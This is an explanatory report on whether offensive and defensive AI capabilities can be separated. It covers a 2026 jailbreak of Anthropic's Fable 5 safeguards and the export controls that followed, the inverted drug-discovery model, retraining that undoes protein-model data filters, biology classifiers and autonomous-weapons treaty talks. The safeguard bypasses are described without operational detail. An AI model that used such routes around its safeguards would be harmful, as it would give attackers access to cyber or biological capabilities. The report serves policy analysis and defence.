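The reason Lutnick gave in his letter was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

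Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes a fuller public account from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks said the safeguards separated the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities, so a way around them was serious by definition. He said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. He also thought Anthropic was inconsistent, because it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

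Other officials went further, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the stronger version (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). An official also answered the objection that other models could do the same things, saying that models less capable than Mythos did not pose the same risk (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

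In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for such assessments. According to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026), Kessler saw the controls as a step toward objective standards for all the most advanced models.

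Anthropic thought the government was treating routine defensive work as a dangerous capability. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws in the demonstration it had seen as few, minor and already known. Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. People close to the company said the government had approved the release, then given it 90 minutes to withdraw the model without explaining the threat. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process. It also warned that recalling a model over such a narrow failure would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

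Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Many security experts sided with Anthropic. By June 16, nearly 150 of them had signed an open letter organized by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media reports that they argued the technique had only enabled secure code review, and that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

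Finding flaws is both routine defensive work and the start of an attack, so Anthropic and the government could not settle their dispute by classifying it as one or the other. They were also judging different things. Anthropic judged what the researchers had obtained from Fable 5, and on that question the public evidence favors the company. Outsiders can easily repeat its comparison with other models, whereas the government has not published tests showing that anyone reached the full abilities of Mythos.

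The government was judging what the model could do if its safeguards failed. This was a reasonable concern, because Anthropic had thought Mythos too dangerous to release to the public and had conceded that perfect safeguards were probably impossible. But no company can release such a model if any way around the safeguards is unacceptable. Counting only serious failures requires someone to rate how serious each one is, and the industry had no agreed scale for doing so.

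The safety margin made the disagreement worse. Because Anthropic blocks many harmless requests, people will sometimes find ways to get harmless answers that Fable 5 was supposed to refuse. Anthropic considers this a minor failure, but an official can see it as a failure of the safeguards that keep people from using a cyberweapon. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for the severity of such bypasses with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates a bypass by how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to find.

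The controls were also poorly matched to the problem because they sorted users by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American with no security job could have kept using Fable 5, while a British hospital's security team could not have. The legal basis for the controls was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had long held that remote use of software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to let the department control such use.

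The settlement came in stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed selected American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile changed its safeguards, but a US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency judged the first changes insufficient (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which makes the model less useful to defenders.

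Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on future releases. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

### What sorting by user leaves open

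Limiting access to chosen users lets defenders search for flaws with a model that most attackers do not have. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, this case helped the defender most. A company can also change its list of users much faster than governments can renegotiate a treaty, though somebody has to decide who belongs on the list.

Companies have commercial reasons to favor large customers, and they may misjudge whom they can trust. The White House said that before the June dispute Anthropic had given Mythos to an organization abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the organization was a global telecommunications company, and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without being threatened with export controls. Governments may have better intelligence about such ties, but they also have political reasons to favor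 some users. In June the US government was deciding who could use Mythos 5 while it was in a separate legal fight with Anthropic over the military use of its models. Neither companies nor governments have an easy way to vet someone like Otto, the reporter with no security background who found a critical flaw.

Foreign defenders have the least control over their access. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. When Mythos 5 returned on June 26, it went only to American organizations, and in early July it was still unclear when allies would get it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defense, and that a country that depends on foreign models can lose that access within days.

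They compare this with satellite navigation. Because the United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its long alliance with Washington. Countries may now want their own AI models for the same reason, and each new developer would make access harder to control. Rivals such as China have even less reason to accept the arrangement, because it worsens their security dilemma.

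Attackers can also steal access. Tom's Hardware reports that in April outsiders gained access to the restricted version of Mythos using information from a data breach. Every organization with access is another possible target for thieves, and the most important defenders are already attractive ones. Closer monitoring can detect when an account has been stolen, but a security firm may not want Anthropic to read about its clients' weaknesses.

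Sorting users does not work at all for models that anyone can download. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one such model, the very large Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests of it by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploits for 41 recent browser-engine flaws:** ran its own code, the most serious outcome | 0 | 20 on average, for the most capable |
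| **Simulated company network of 32 steps:** average progress | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| **The same network:** completed the whole attack | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 or 7 of 10 attempts |

The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not have got these results from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The closed models were still far ahead at writing exploits, so restricting them kept a valuable tool from attackers. But Kimi K3, which is downloadable, could sometimes break through a weakly defended network from start to finish, and no company can take it back from a user who turns out to be a criminal. Once downloadable models catch up with Mythos 5, restricting access to it will protect very little. Defenders have to repair their software before then, and repairs can be slow, as they were with PHP.

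## Can AI capabilities in biology be separated?

Restricting who may use a model protects little once anyone can download it, and Bengio and colleagues note that most AI tools made for biology are already free to download. Separating defensive capabilities from offensive ones would therefore be even more useful in biology than in cybersecurity.

### The drug-discovery test of 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new drugs, was preparing a conference talk on how people might misuse such AI. Its software proposed molecules and favored those it predicted would be less toxic. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the company set it to look for toxic molecules instead. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that this took a couple of small changes and less than six hours. According to Asimov Press' *AI Offers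 Poisons, People Make Decisions*, the software produced tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be potent chemical weapons.

Software that helps drug designers avoid poisonous molecules has to predict which molecules are poisonous, and a poisoner can use the same predictions to find them. Removing the ability to find poisons would therefore remove the ability to avoid them. Models that predict how mutations change a virus have the same problem, because vaccine developers and attackers both want to know which changes would make the virus more dangerous.

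King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper, which one of the university's academics had co-written, as a "wake-up call" for drug companies. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) thought the alarm unreasonable because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. The objection is fair for the test, which produced only a list of predictions. Someone who wants to poison people already has many chemicals to choose from, and would still have to make and use one. The objection is weaker in biology, where a new design might get past defenses built for known diseases.

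AI has advanced a great deal since 2022. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who used a biological model to design from scratch a substantially altered virus that infects bacteria, not people. General-purpose models have also become good at biology. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94 percent of experts in one study at troubleshooting virology experiments. AI agents can now operate specialized biological tools for people who don't know how to use them. A survey of 375 such tools found safeguards against misuse in only 3 percent. Some experts still think that the need to get equipment and materials and carry out difficult laboratory work would stop most novices.

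### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Some developers try to separate capabilities before training starts by leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data, so that the model can do little with them. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) measured what this achieves by training models of five sizes on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein. The score is the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The table shows how much the score improved from the smallest model to the largest.

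| Training data | Improvement on viral proteins | Improvement on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| **All proteins** | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| **No viral proteins** | 0.071 | 0.231 |

When viral data was left out of training, making the models larger improved their performance on viral proteins only 36 percent as much as before, but improved it almost as much as before on other proteins. That is a cleaner separation than anyone has managed for finding software flaws. However, most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and on some other families the models did almost as well as they had with viral data.

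The separation was also cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues retrained the models on the missing proteins, and restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. They did not count the cost of finding the data, but most of it is public. They tested only one family of models, and they measured predictions about viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

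Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, had already found a similar weakness in Evo 2. They retrained it on some viruses and tested it on a closely related virus they had held back. After less than an hour of retraining on one chip, it modeled that virus about as well as the harmless sequences in its original training data. Retraining helped much less with more distantly related viruses, and in one case it didn't help at all. But even without retraining, the model contained some useful knowledge about viruses.

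The same method may last somewhat longer in language models. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) appeared to withstand more retraining than earlier studies had tried. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable data could remove this safeguard for less than $100.

Leaving data out of training is therefore a weak safeguard for a model that anyone can download and retrain. It could work better if the data were also hard to get, since the protein models learned little about virus families that were missing from their training. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a proposal from researchers at RAND, an American research institute, to give only legitimate scientists access to the data that is easiest to misuse. This could slow research, and it would do little about data already public.

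Even a filter that nobody could undo would not separate defense from attack, because it removes knowledge of a whole subject, such as viruses, which vaccine makers need as much as attackers do. Some researchers are trying to confine the dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model. The model's developer could then remove that part before release and keep a complete version for trusted users.

### Narrowing a safety classifier

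Anthropic also defined its biology restrictions by subject. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety classifier blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports an immediate backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic had expected the block to frustrate people who asked harmless questions, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

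Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the classifier in August. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, with advice from inside and outside experts, and retrained it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier passed about 85 percent fewer biology requests to the weaker model. People can now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or laboratory results, and doctors can get more help with clinical work.

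This was an improvement, but it dealt with the easier part of the problem, separating everyday questions from specialist research. The new classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers can't use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic explains that good and harmful research often look alike. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the germ they want to protect people from. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A skilled attacker can present a dangerous request as this kind of research.

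Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful requests and dual-use research. But it did not say how many dangerous requests get through, so outsiders can't judge whether the change made the model less safe. That matters because Anthropic's tests suggest Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help they couldn't find elsewhere.

For specialist research, AI companies have gone back to sorting users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to apply for advanced capabilities through a verification program. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, once OpenAI has considered their security and intended use. The company acknowledges that its ordinary safeguards can make legitimate research difficult.

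### Protections that give an attacker little

Some technologies protect people without revealing much about how to cause harm. The table lists four of the defenses against biological attacks that Bengio and colleagues identify, and what each might give an attacker.

| Protection | What it does for defenders | What it might give an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleaning indoor air** | Removes many kinds of germs, including ones nobody has identified | Almost nothing, except protection for the attacker's own people |
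| **Detecting outbreaks** | Gives health services more time to isolate the sick and prepare treatments | Perhaps some idea of what the system would miss |
| **Screening DNA orders** | Helps suppliers refuse to make genetic material for a dangerous germ | A way to test whether an order would be refused, if the attacker has the software |
| **Producing vaccines faster** | Shortens the time during which people have no protection | For a state, a way to protect its own people before an attack |

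Cleaning indoor air is the most clearly defensive of these. Like a fortification, it passes Jervis's test for a purely defensive weapon. AI that helped engineers design cheaper filters would be an easy project for a funder to support.

Screening is harder to classify because the software has to recognize dangerous sequences, much as Urbina's software had to recognize poisons. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that in late 2025 researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that they kept their function but most commercial screening programs missed them. Anyone improving the software needs to know about such gaps. Screening is still mostly protective, as long as suppliers control the software and the results of such tests.

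Even a vaccine could help an attacker, although vaccine research is among the peaceful purposes that the Biological Weapons Convention allows. A state that had secretly vaccinated its own people could release a disease with less risk to itself, much as a missile shield could make it safer to strike first. The danger is smaller than with missile shields, because it is hard to vaccinate a whole population in secret. A government can also remove most of the danger by sharing the vaccine with other countries.

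### Why a vaccine is slower than a software repair

The PHP repair was slow to write, but website owners could install it within hours of its release. After scientists design a vaccine, they have to test it on people and get it approved. Factories then have to make enough doses, and health workers have to administer them. AI can shorten the design stage, but a trial still takes time because researchers have to wait to see whether the vaccine is safe and works.

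The delay matters because a disease spreads in the meantime. Suppose 100 people have caught a new disease, the total doubles every week, and a vaccine takes 14 weeks. By then about 1.6 million people will have caught it. If cleaner air and early isolation slow the doubling to once every two weeks, the total after 14 weeks will be only 12,800. Protections already in place when an outbreak starts can therefore prevent many infections even if they don't stop the outbreak.

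Attackers can usually learn much less about how to do harm from a vaccine than from a published software patch. But most vaccines protect against only one disease or a few related ones, so in Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, separate vaccines could never cover every point an attacker might use. Clean air comes closer to full coverage because it works against many airborne germs at once, though only in buildings that have it.

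### Who has the advantage?

Bengio and colleagues write that in biosecurity "one study suggests that offence is currently favoured", and that AI may tilt the balance further. The study is RAND's *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes it as five differences between attackers and defenders, four of which favor attackers. Germs spread faster than people can develop and distribute vaccines. Attacking is cheaper than defending. An attacker can choose one germ, while defenders have to prepare for more than 1,500 known ones and countless possible variants. Attackers can fail and try again, whereas a single failure of defense could be catastrophic.

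The fifth difference favors defenders, who have more money, better laboratories and open access to scientific knowledge, while attackers have to work in secret. According to Turner, this advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes it easier to use.

A count of four differences against one doesn't show which side has the advantage, because one large difference can outweigh several small ones. For example, the list compares spending hundreds of thousands of dollars to make a pathogen with spending billions to make vaccines and keep stockpiles. On those figures, Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's would be far below 1. But much of what defenders pay for also protects people from natural diseases, so counting all of it as the cost of stopping an attack is misleading. Failure is also riskier for attackers than the list suggests, since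 a failed attempt may alert the police or infect the attackers themselves.

The defenders' one advantage may be what has kept most people from attempting an attack. If so, AI that gives novices expert help is especially worrying because it directly weakens that advantage. This is a good reason to think AI could help attackers, but the RAND study is weak evidence of this because AI was not the study's main subject.

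Other writers also think attackers have the advantage, but they mostly rely on the same reasoning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that cures would lag behind new threats, and points out that many viruses still have no cure. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who also sees an "asymmetry between attack and defense in biology" but thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense. Attackers probably have the advantage today, but nobody has measured how large it is or how much AI has changed it.

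## Could a treaty on military AI rest on the distinction?

Inspectors in a vaccine laboratory have to ask whether the work is military at all. An armed drone or a missile battery is plainly military, so a treaty on military AI would seem to have the easier task of only separating attack from defense.

### Four systems an inspector might visit

**Automated missile interception** is the most familiar of these systems. Warships carry automatic guns that track and shoot down incoming missiles, because the missiles arrive too fast for a sailor to aim. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* notes that armies have mostly used autonomous weapons for close defense of this kind, but that such defenses can also protect an invading force. Suppose a country fires 50 missiles at an approaching landing fleet, and all of them would hit if the ships were undefended. If the fleet's guns stop 80 percent, only 10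 hit, and most of the troops may reach the beach.

An inspector could count the guns and see whether they were mounted on a ship or set in concrete, but could not tell where the ship would sail. The ABM treaty limited even fixed interceptors, which cannot accompany an invasion, because a national missile shield can make a first strike safer for the country that launches it.

Drone swarms have to divide up their targets so that ten drones do not all chase the same one. A swarm needs this ability whether it is attacking radars or defending against other drones. Kallenborn describes militaries developing cheap swarms to overwhelm air defenses so that crewed aircraft can follow safely, while the threat of such swarms drives improvements in the defenses.

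In July 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single manager for "unmanned offensive and defensive systems", according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). He also issued guidance to speed up the purchase of counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). A buyer can favor defensive weapons because it knows what it wants them for, but a foreign inspector would see only the aircraft, their range and what they carry. The inspector could easily tell a short-range drone with a net from a bomber, but could not rule out that a drone built to ram other drones would be used to ram a truck.

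**Target recognition** is even harder to inspect. Software that can pick out a tank in a camera image works the same way whichever country the tank is in. Kallenborn points out that attackers can use such systems to find weak points, and defenders can use them to track an attacker's movements and plan ambushes.

In June 2025, Ukraine used the technology to defend itself against an invasion by attacking airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, operators chose the final target groups, but the drones could identify and prioritize targets themselves and adjust their flight after losing radio contact.

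Kallenborn thinks unreliable autonomous weapons may favor defenders, who can more easily shape the battlefield to confuse the weapons. In Syria, Russia's Uran-9 robot vehicle struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away. Such unreliability may affect which side has the advantage, but it doesn't give an inspector a feature to look for when classifying a weapon as offensive or defensive. The inspector would find a camera and a computer, and the owner could change the software the next day.

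**Sensors that could find hidden submarines** carry no weapons, yet they could be the most dangerous of the four. Jervis's safest nuclear world depends on missile submarines staying hidden. Some researchers argue that large networks of underwater sensors, drones and patrol craft could make them easy to detect. Kallenborn doubts that using such a network would be simple, because its owner would have to process a huge amount of data and then strike every submarine found.

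The same network could protect harbors and merchant ships from enemy submarines. Suppose a rival has 10 missile submarines, and the network has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 10 is then about 35 percent, so an attacker would probably face retaliation. If the chance for each submarine rises to 99 percent, the chance of finding all 10 rises to about 90 percent.

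An inspector might learn where some of the sensors are, and sensors beside the owner's harbors would look more protective than those in the rival's patrol areas. But the improvement from 90 to 99 percent could come entirely from better software in a building on land.

### The Pentagon's exemption for local defense

The United States already has a rule that uses a defensive category. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive exempts some of these weapons from the senior review if they serve "local defense".

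The table compares the conditions for that exemption with the department's 2012 wording.

| What the exemption depends on | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervision** | A human supervises the weapon | An operator supervises the weapon |
| **Target** | Anything except humans | Only "materiel targets", meaning equipment |
| **Type of attack** | "Time-critical or saturation attacks", which come very fast or in large numbers | The same |
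| **What the weapon protects** | Manned installations and platforms, such as bases and ships | Installations with personnel and platforms with people aboard |
| **Where the weapon is** | On board, if it protects a platform | On board or elsewhere in a defensive network |
| **Technical design** | No separate condition | No separate condition |

The exemption therefore depends on supervision, the target and what the weapon protects. Location matters less than it did in 2012, because the weapon no longer has to be on the ship or at the base it defends. The exemption also depends on intention, since the directive covers weapons "intended to be used" in these ways. The department requires officials to document that intention, but a rival government would be unlikely to accept the documents as proof.

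Although Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new directive did not radically change the old one, the department did widen the exemption. A new clause covers supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. It does not repeat the limits to local defense and to fast or massed attacks.

These conditions don't require the protected vehicle to be on a defensive mission, so an automatic gun on a landing ship could qualify as easily as one guarding an airbase at home. In the directive, "defense" means protecting something from an incoming threat, even if that thing is on its way to attack.

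That definition may be good enough for the department's purpose, because a mistake would only let a weapon skip an extra review. The weapon would still have to go through testing and comply with the law of war. The directive also doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out. In 2019, the department told Breaking Defense, a military news site, that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review. If a treaty used the same definition to decide which weapons to ban, a state could keep most of an invasion force's automated defenses by calling them exempt.

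The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed platforms, so it leaves out unarmed networks for finding submarines. Its definitions are also easy to change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. A government can revise its own rules this often, but its rivals would be suspicious if it kept revising the definitions in a treaty.

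### What the UN talks decided

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. In 2022 China proposed sorting autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. China described an unacceptable weapon as lethal, free of human control throughout its task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable one would stay under human control, and people could suspend it at any time.

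If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, China's ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want. The same year, France, Germany and several other European states proposed a broader ban on lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They would regulate the rest.

Neither proposal classifies weapons as offensive or defensive. An automatic gun defending a city might be unacceptable if nobody could control it, while an invader's closely supervised drone could be acceptable. This approach avoids the question that divided the tank experts in 1932, but it requires states to agree on what human control means.

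The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favor of binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate them within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Other states backed a 2028 deadline.

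All 128 parties have to agree to a decision, so a majority was not enough. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft at around 2 a.m. on the last night would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

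The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain. According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026), experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Løvold, who clearly favors a treaty, thinks its supporters will now have to pursue one elsewhere.

Russia objected to negotiating any binding rules, so the conference did not really test whether human control is a workable dividing line. But it does show that avoiding the word "offensive" doesn't make agreement easy. As in April 1932, governments agreed on wording by leaving the hard decisions to experts.

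### The proposals of November 2026

Three broader proposals for international rules on AI appeared the same month, and none relies on a class of offensive AI.

| Proposal | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| **Paris Call** (November 9) | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| **UN Secretary-General's framework** (November 23) | A global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight |
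| **Manchester Compact** (November 30) | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use |

The Paris Call is the only one of the three that anyone has signed. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, that the United States and China did not, and that it sets no common limits on risk. The other two are still plans. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) describes the Secretary-General's plan, and the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Britain's in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

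All three focus on how people test, supervise and report on AI. Governments can start this work without deciding whether finding software flaws is offensive. But they would still have to decide what counts as a serious incident, and a military that discovers a dangerous fault in its own weapon has good reason not to tell a rival.

### What else a treaty could limit

Treaty writers have several alternatives to an offensive class. The table gives rough judgments of how each would work between rivals.

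| What the treaty limits | Example | Could rivals agree on the line? | Could they check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offensive weapons** | No "offensive" autonomous weapons | Unlikely, since each would defend its own | Rarely, because the same system can serve both sides |
| **Human control** | An operator approves every target | On the phrase, but less on its meaning | Poorly, because the weapon can look the same either way |
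| **Targets** | No autonomous attacks on people | Partly | Mostly after an attack |
| **Numbers and places** | A ceiling on large armed drones near a border | Yes, if they accept the balance of forces it creates | Fairly well for large vehicles, poorly for small drones |
| **Computing power** | A ceiling on the size of data centers | On a figure, perhaps, but it would restrict civilian AI too | Fairly well for large sites, but not for what they run |
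| **Uses** | No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Yes, for a few narrow uses | Poorly in advance |

**Human control** has the most support in the UN talks, but it is very hard for outsiders to observe. Just Security cites the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to attack each target. Whether such a drone counts as autonomous therefore depends partly on how its owner runs it. An inspector who saw an operator approve a target would not know whether the army planned to require that approval in a war.

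Even witnesses to an attack may not know whether the weapon was autonomous. A 2021 UN report described the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

The meaning of human control is also uncertain even when everyone knows the facts. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before the launch. The tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones hunt them down one by one, it is unclear whether a person has still chosen the targets. The US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not settle this, and American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible.

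A US Senate committee tried to make the standard more concrete in June 2026. Its draft would require ways for operators to supervise and stop a weapon, and records of the data and logic the weapon used to select targets (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). An inspector could check those records, but a rival who read them could also learn how to fool the weapon. A government that would show them to its own legislature might therefore refuse to show them to other countries. The same conflict between detection and secrecy led Vaynman and Volpe to put AI in their dead zone.

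A rule about **targets** is easier to state. The Pentagon's exemption already allows only attacks on equipment, and a treaty could forbid autonomous weapons from selecting people. But equipment often has people inside. A weapon designed to recognize trucks could kill 20 soldiers riding in one without ever selecting a person. Governments could close this gap by allowing autonomous attacks only on missiles and uncrewed vehicles, though armies that want to stop tanks would probably resist. Investigators might be able to prove a violation afterwards from video or wreckage, but they would have to show that no operator had chosen the target.

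**Limits on numbers and locations** are more promising for large systems. Rivals could count big armed drones, uncrewed warships and missile interceptors without examining their software, as states counted tanks under the CFE treaty. They could also agree to keep submarine-hunting sensors out of certain waters, though a small sensor on the seabed would be difficult to find. Such limits would restrict defensive uses too, so each side would have to believe it could still protect itself.

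This approach largely fails for small drones. Kallenborn notes that an autonomous weapon may be as simple as a small drone with a bomb strapped to it. An inspector can't count everything in a country that could be turned into such a weapon. Counting also misses improvements in software, which can make the same 1,000 drones much more dangerous.

A treaty could limit software indirectly by limiting computing power. Training the largest AI models takes big data centers, which use a great deal of electricity and are difficult to hide. Governments could agree to cap their size without defining an offensive capability, as the interwar navies agreed on tonnage. But unlike a battleship, a data center may serve hospitals and banks as well as an army, so a cap low enough to restrict military AI could be very expensive for everyone else. It would also do little about the software inside a drone, which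 has to run on a small computer.

Limits on uses are easiest to agree on when they forbid something that governments already have reasons to avoid. The Senate committee's draft would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country could easily check the other's command system, which is among that country's best-kept secrets. But a government that let a machine start a nuclear war would also endanger itself, so it has a reason to comply even without inspection. Most of the military uses that rivals worry about would give the owner an advantage, so a promise to avoid them would need inspection.

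## Can defensive AI development be favored without a clean split?

Governments, foundations and companies can still decide what to fund when rival governments can't agree on what counts as offensive. The best-known arguments for favoring protective technology don't include the claim that every technology is either offensive or defensive.

### Three versions of the idea

The term "differential technological development" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom doubted that bans would hold, because someone will probably build any technology that is profitable and needs no rare materials or large factories. With the most dangerous technologies, a single violation could be fatal. But governments and funders can influence the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a dangerous tool will appear in 2030 whatever anyone does, and its countermeasure in 2033.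 Funding that brings the countermeasure forward to 2029 would spare people three years without protection.

Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He put developments that help attack and defense equally in a third class, which he considered neutral for security. He made an exception for those by "countries we identify as responsible", because they would strengthen those countries against potential enemies. A rival would identify different countries as responsible.

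*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a principle for research policy, which the group later renamed "risk-sensitive innovation". They sort technologies into four classes by how they affect each other. Most of the examples in the table come from a chapter by Sandberg, a member of the group, also titled *Differential Technology Development*.

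| Class | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk-increasing** | Does gradual harm, or could cause a catastrophe | A new poison that lasts for years in the environment |
| **Safety** | Changes a risky technology so that it does less harm | Equipment that captures a power station's carbon emissions |
| **Defensive** | Reduces the risk without changing the risky technology | Encryption that a quantum computer cannot break |
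| **Substitute** | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

By these definitions, the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 are safety technology, and a repaired version of PHP is defensive technology. A biology model trained without viral data is an attempt at a substitute technology. The same AI model can contribute to technologies in several classes, so a funder has to classify projects rather than models.

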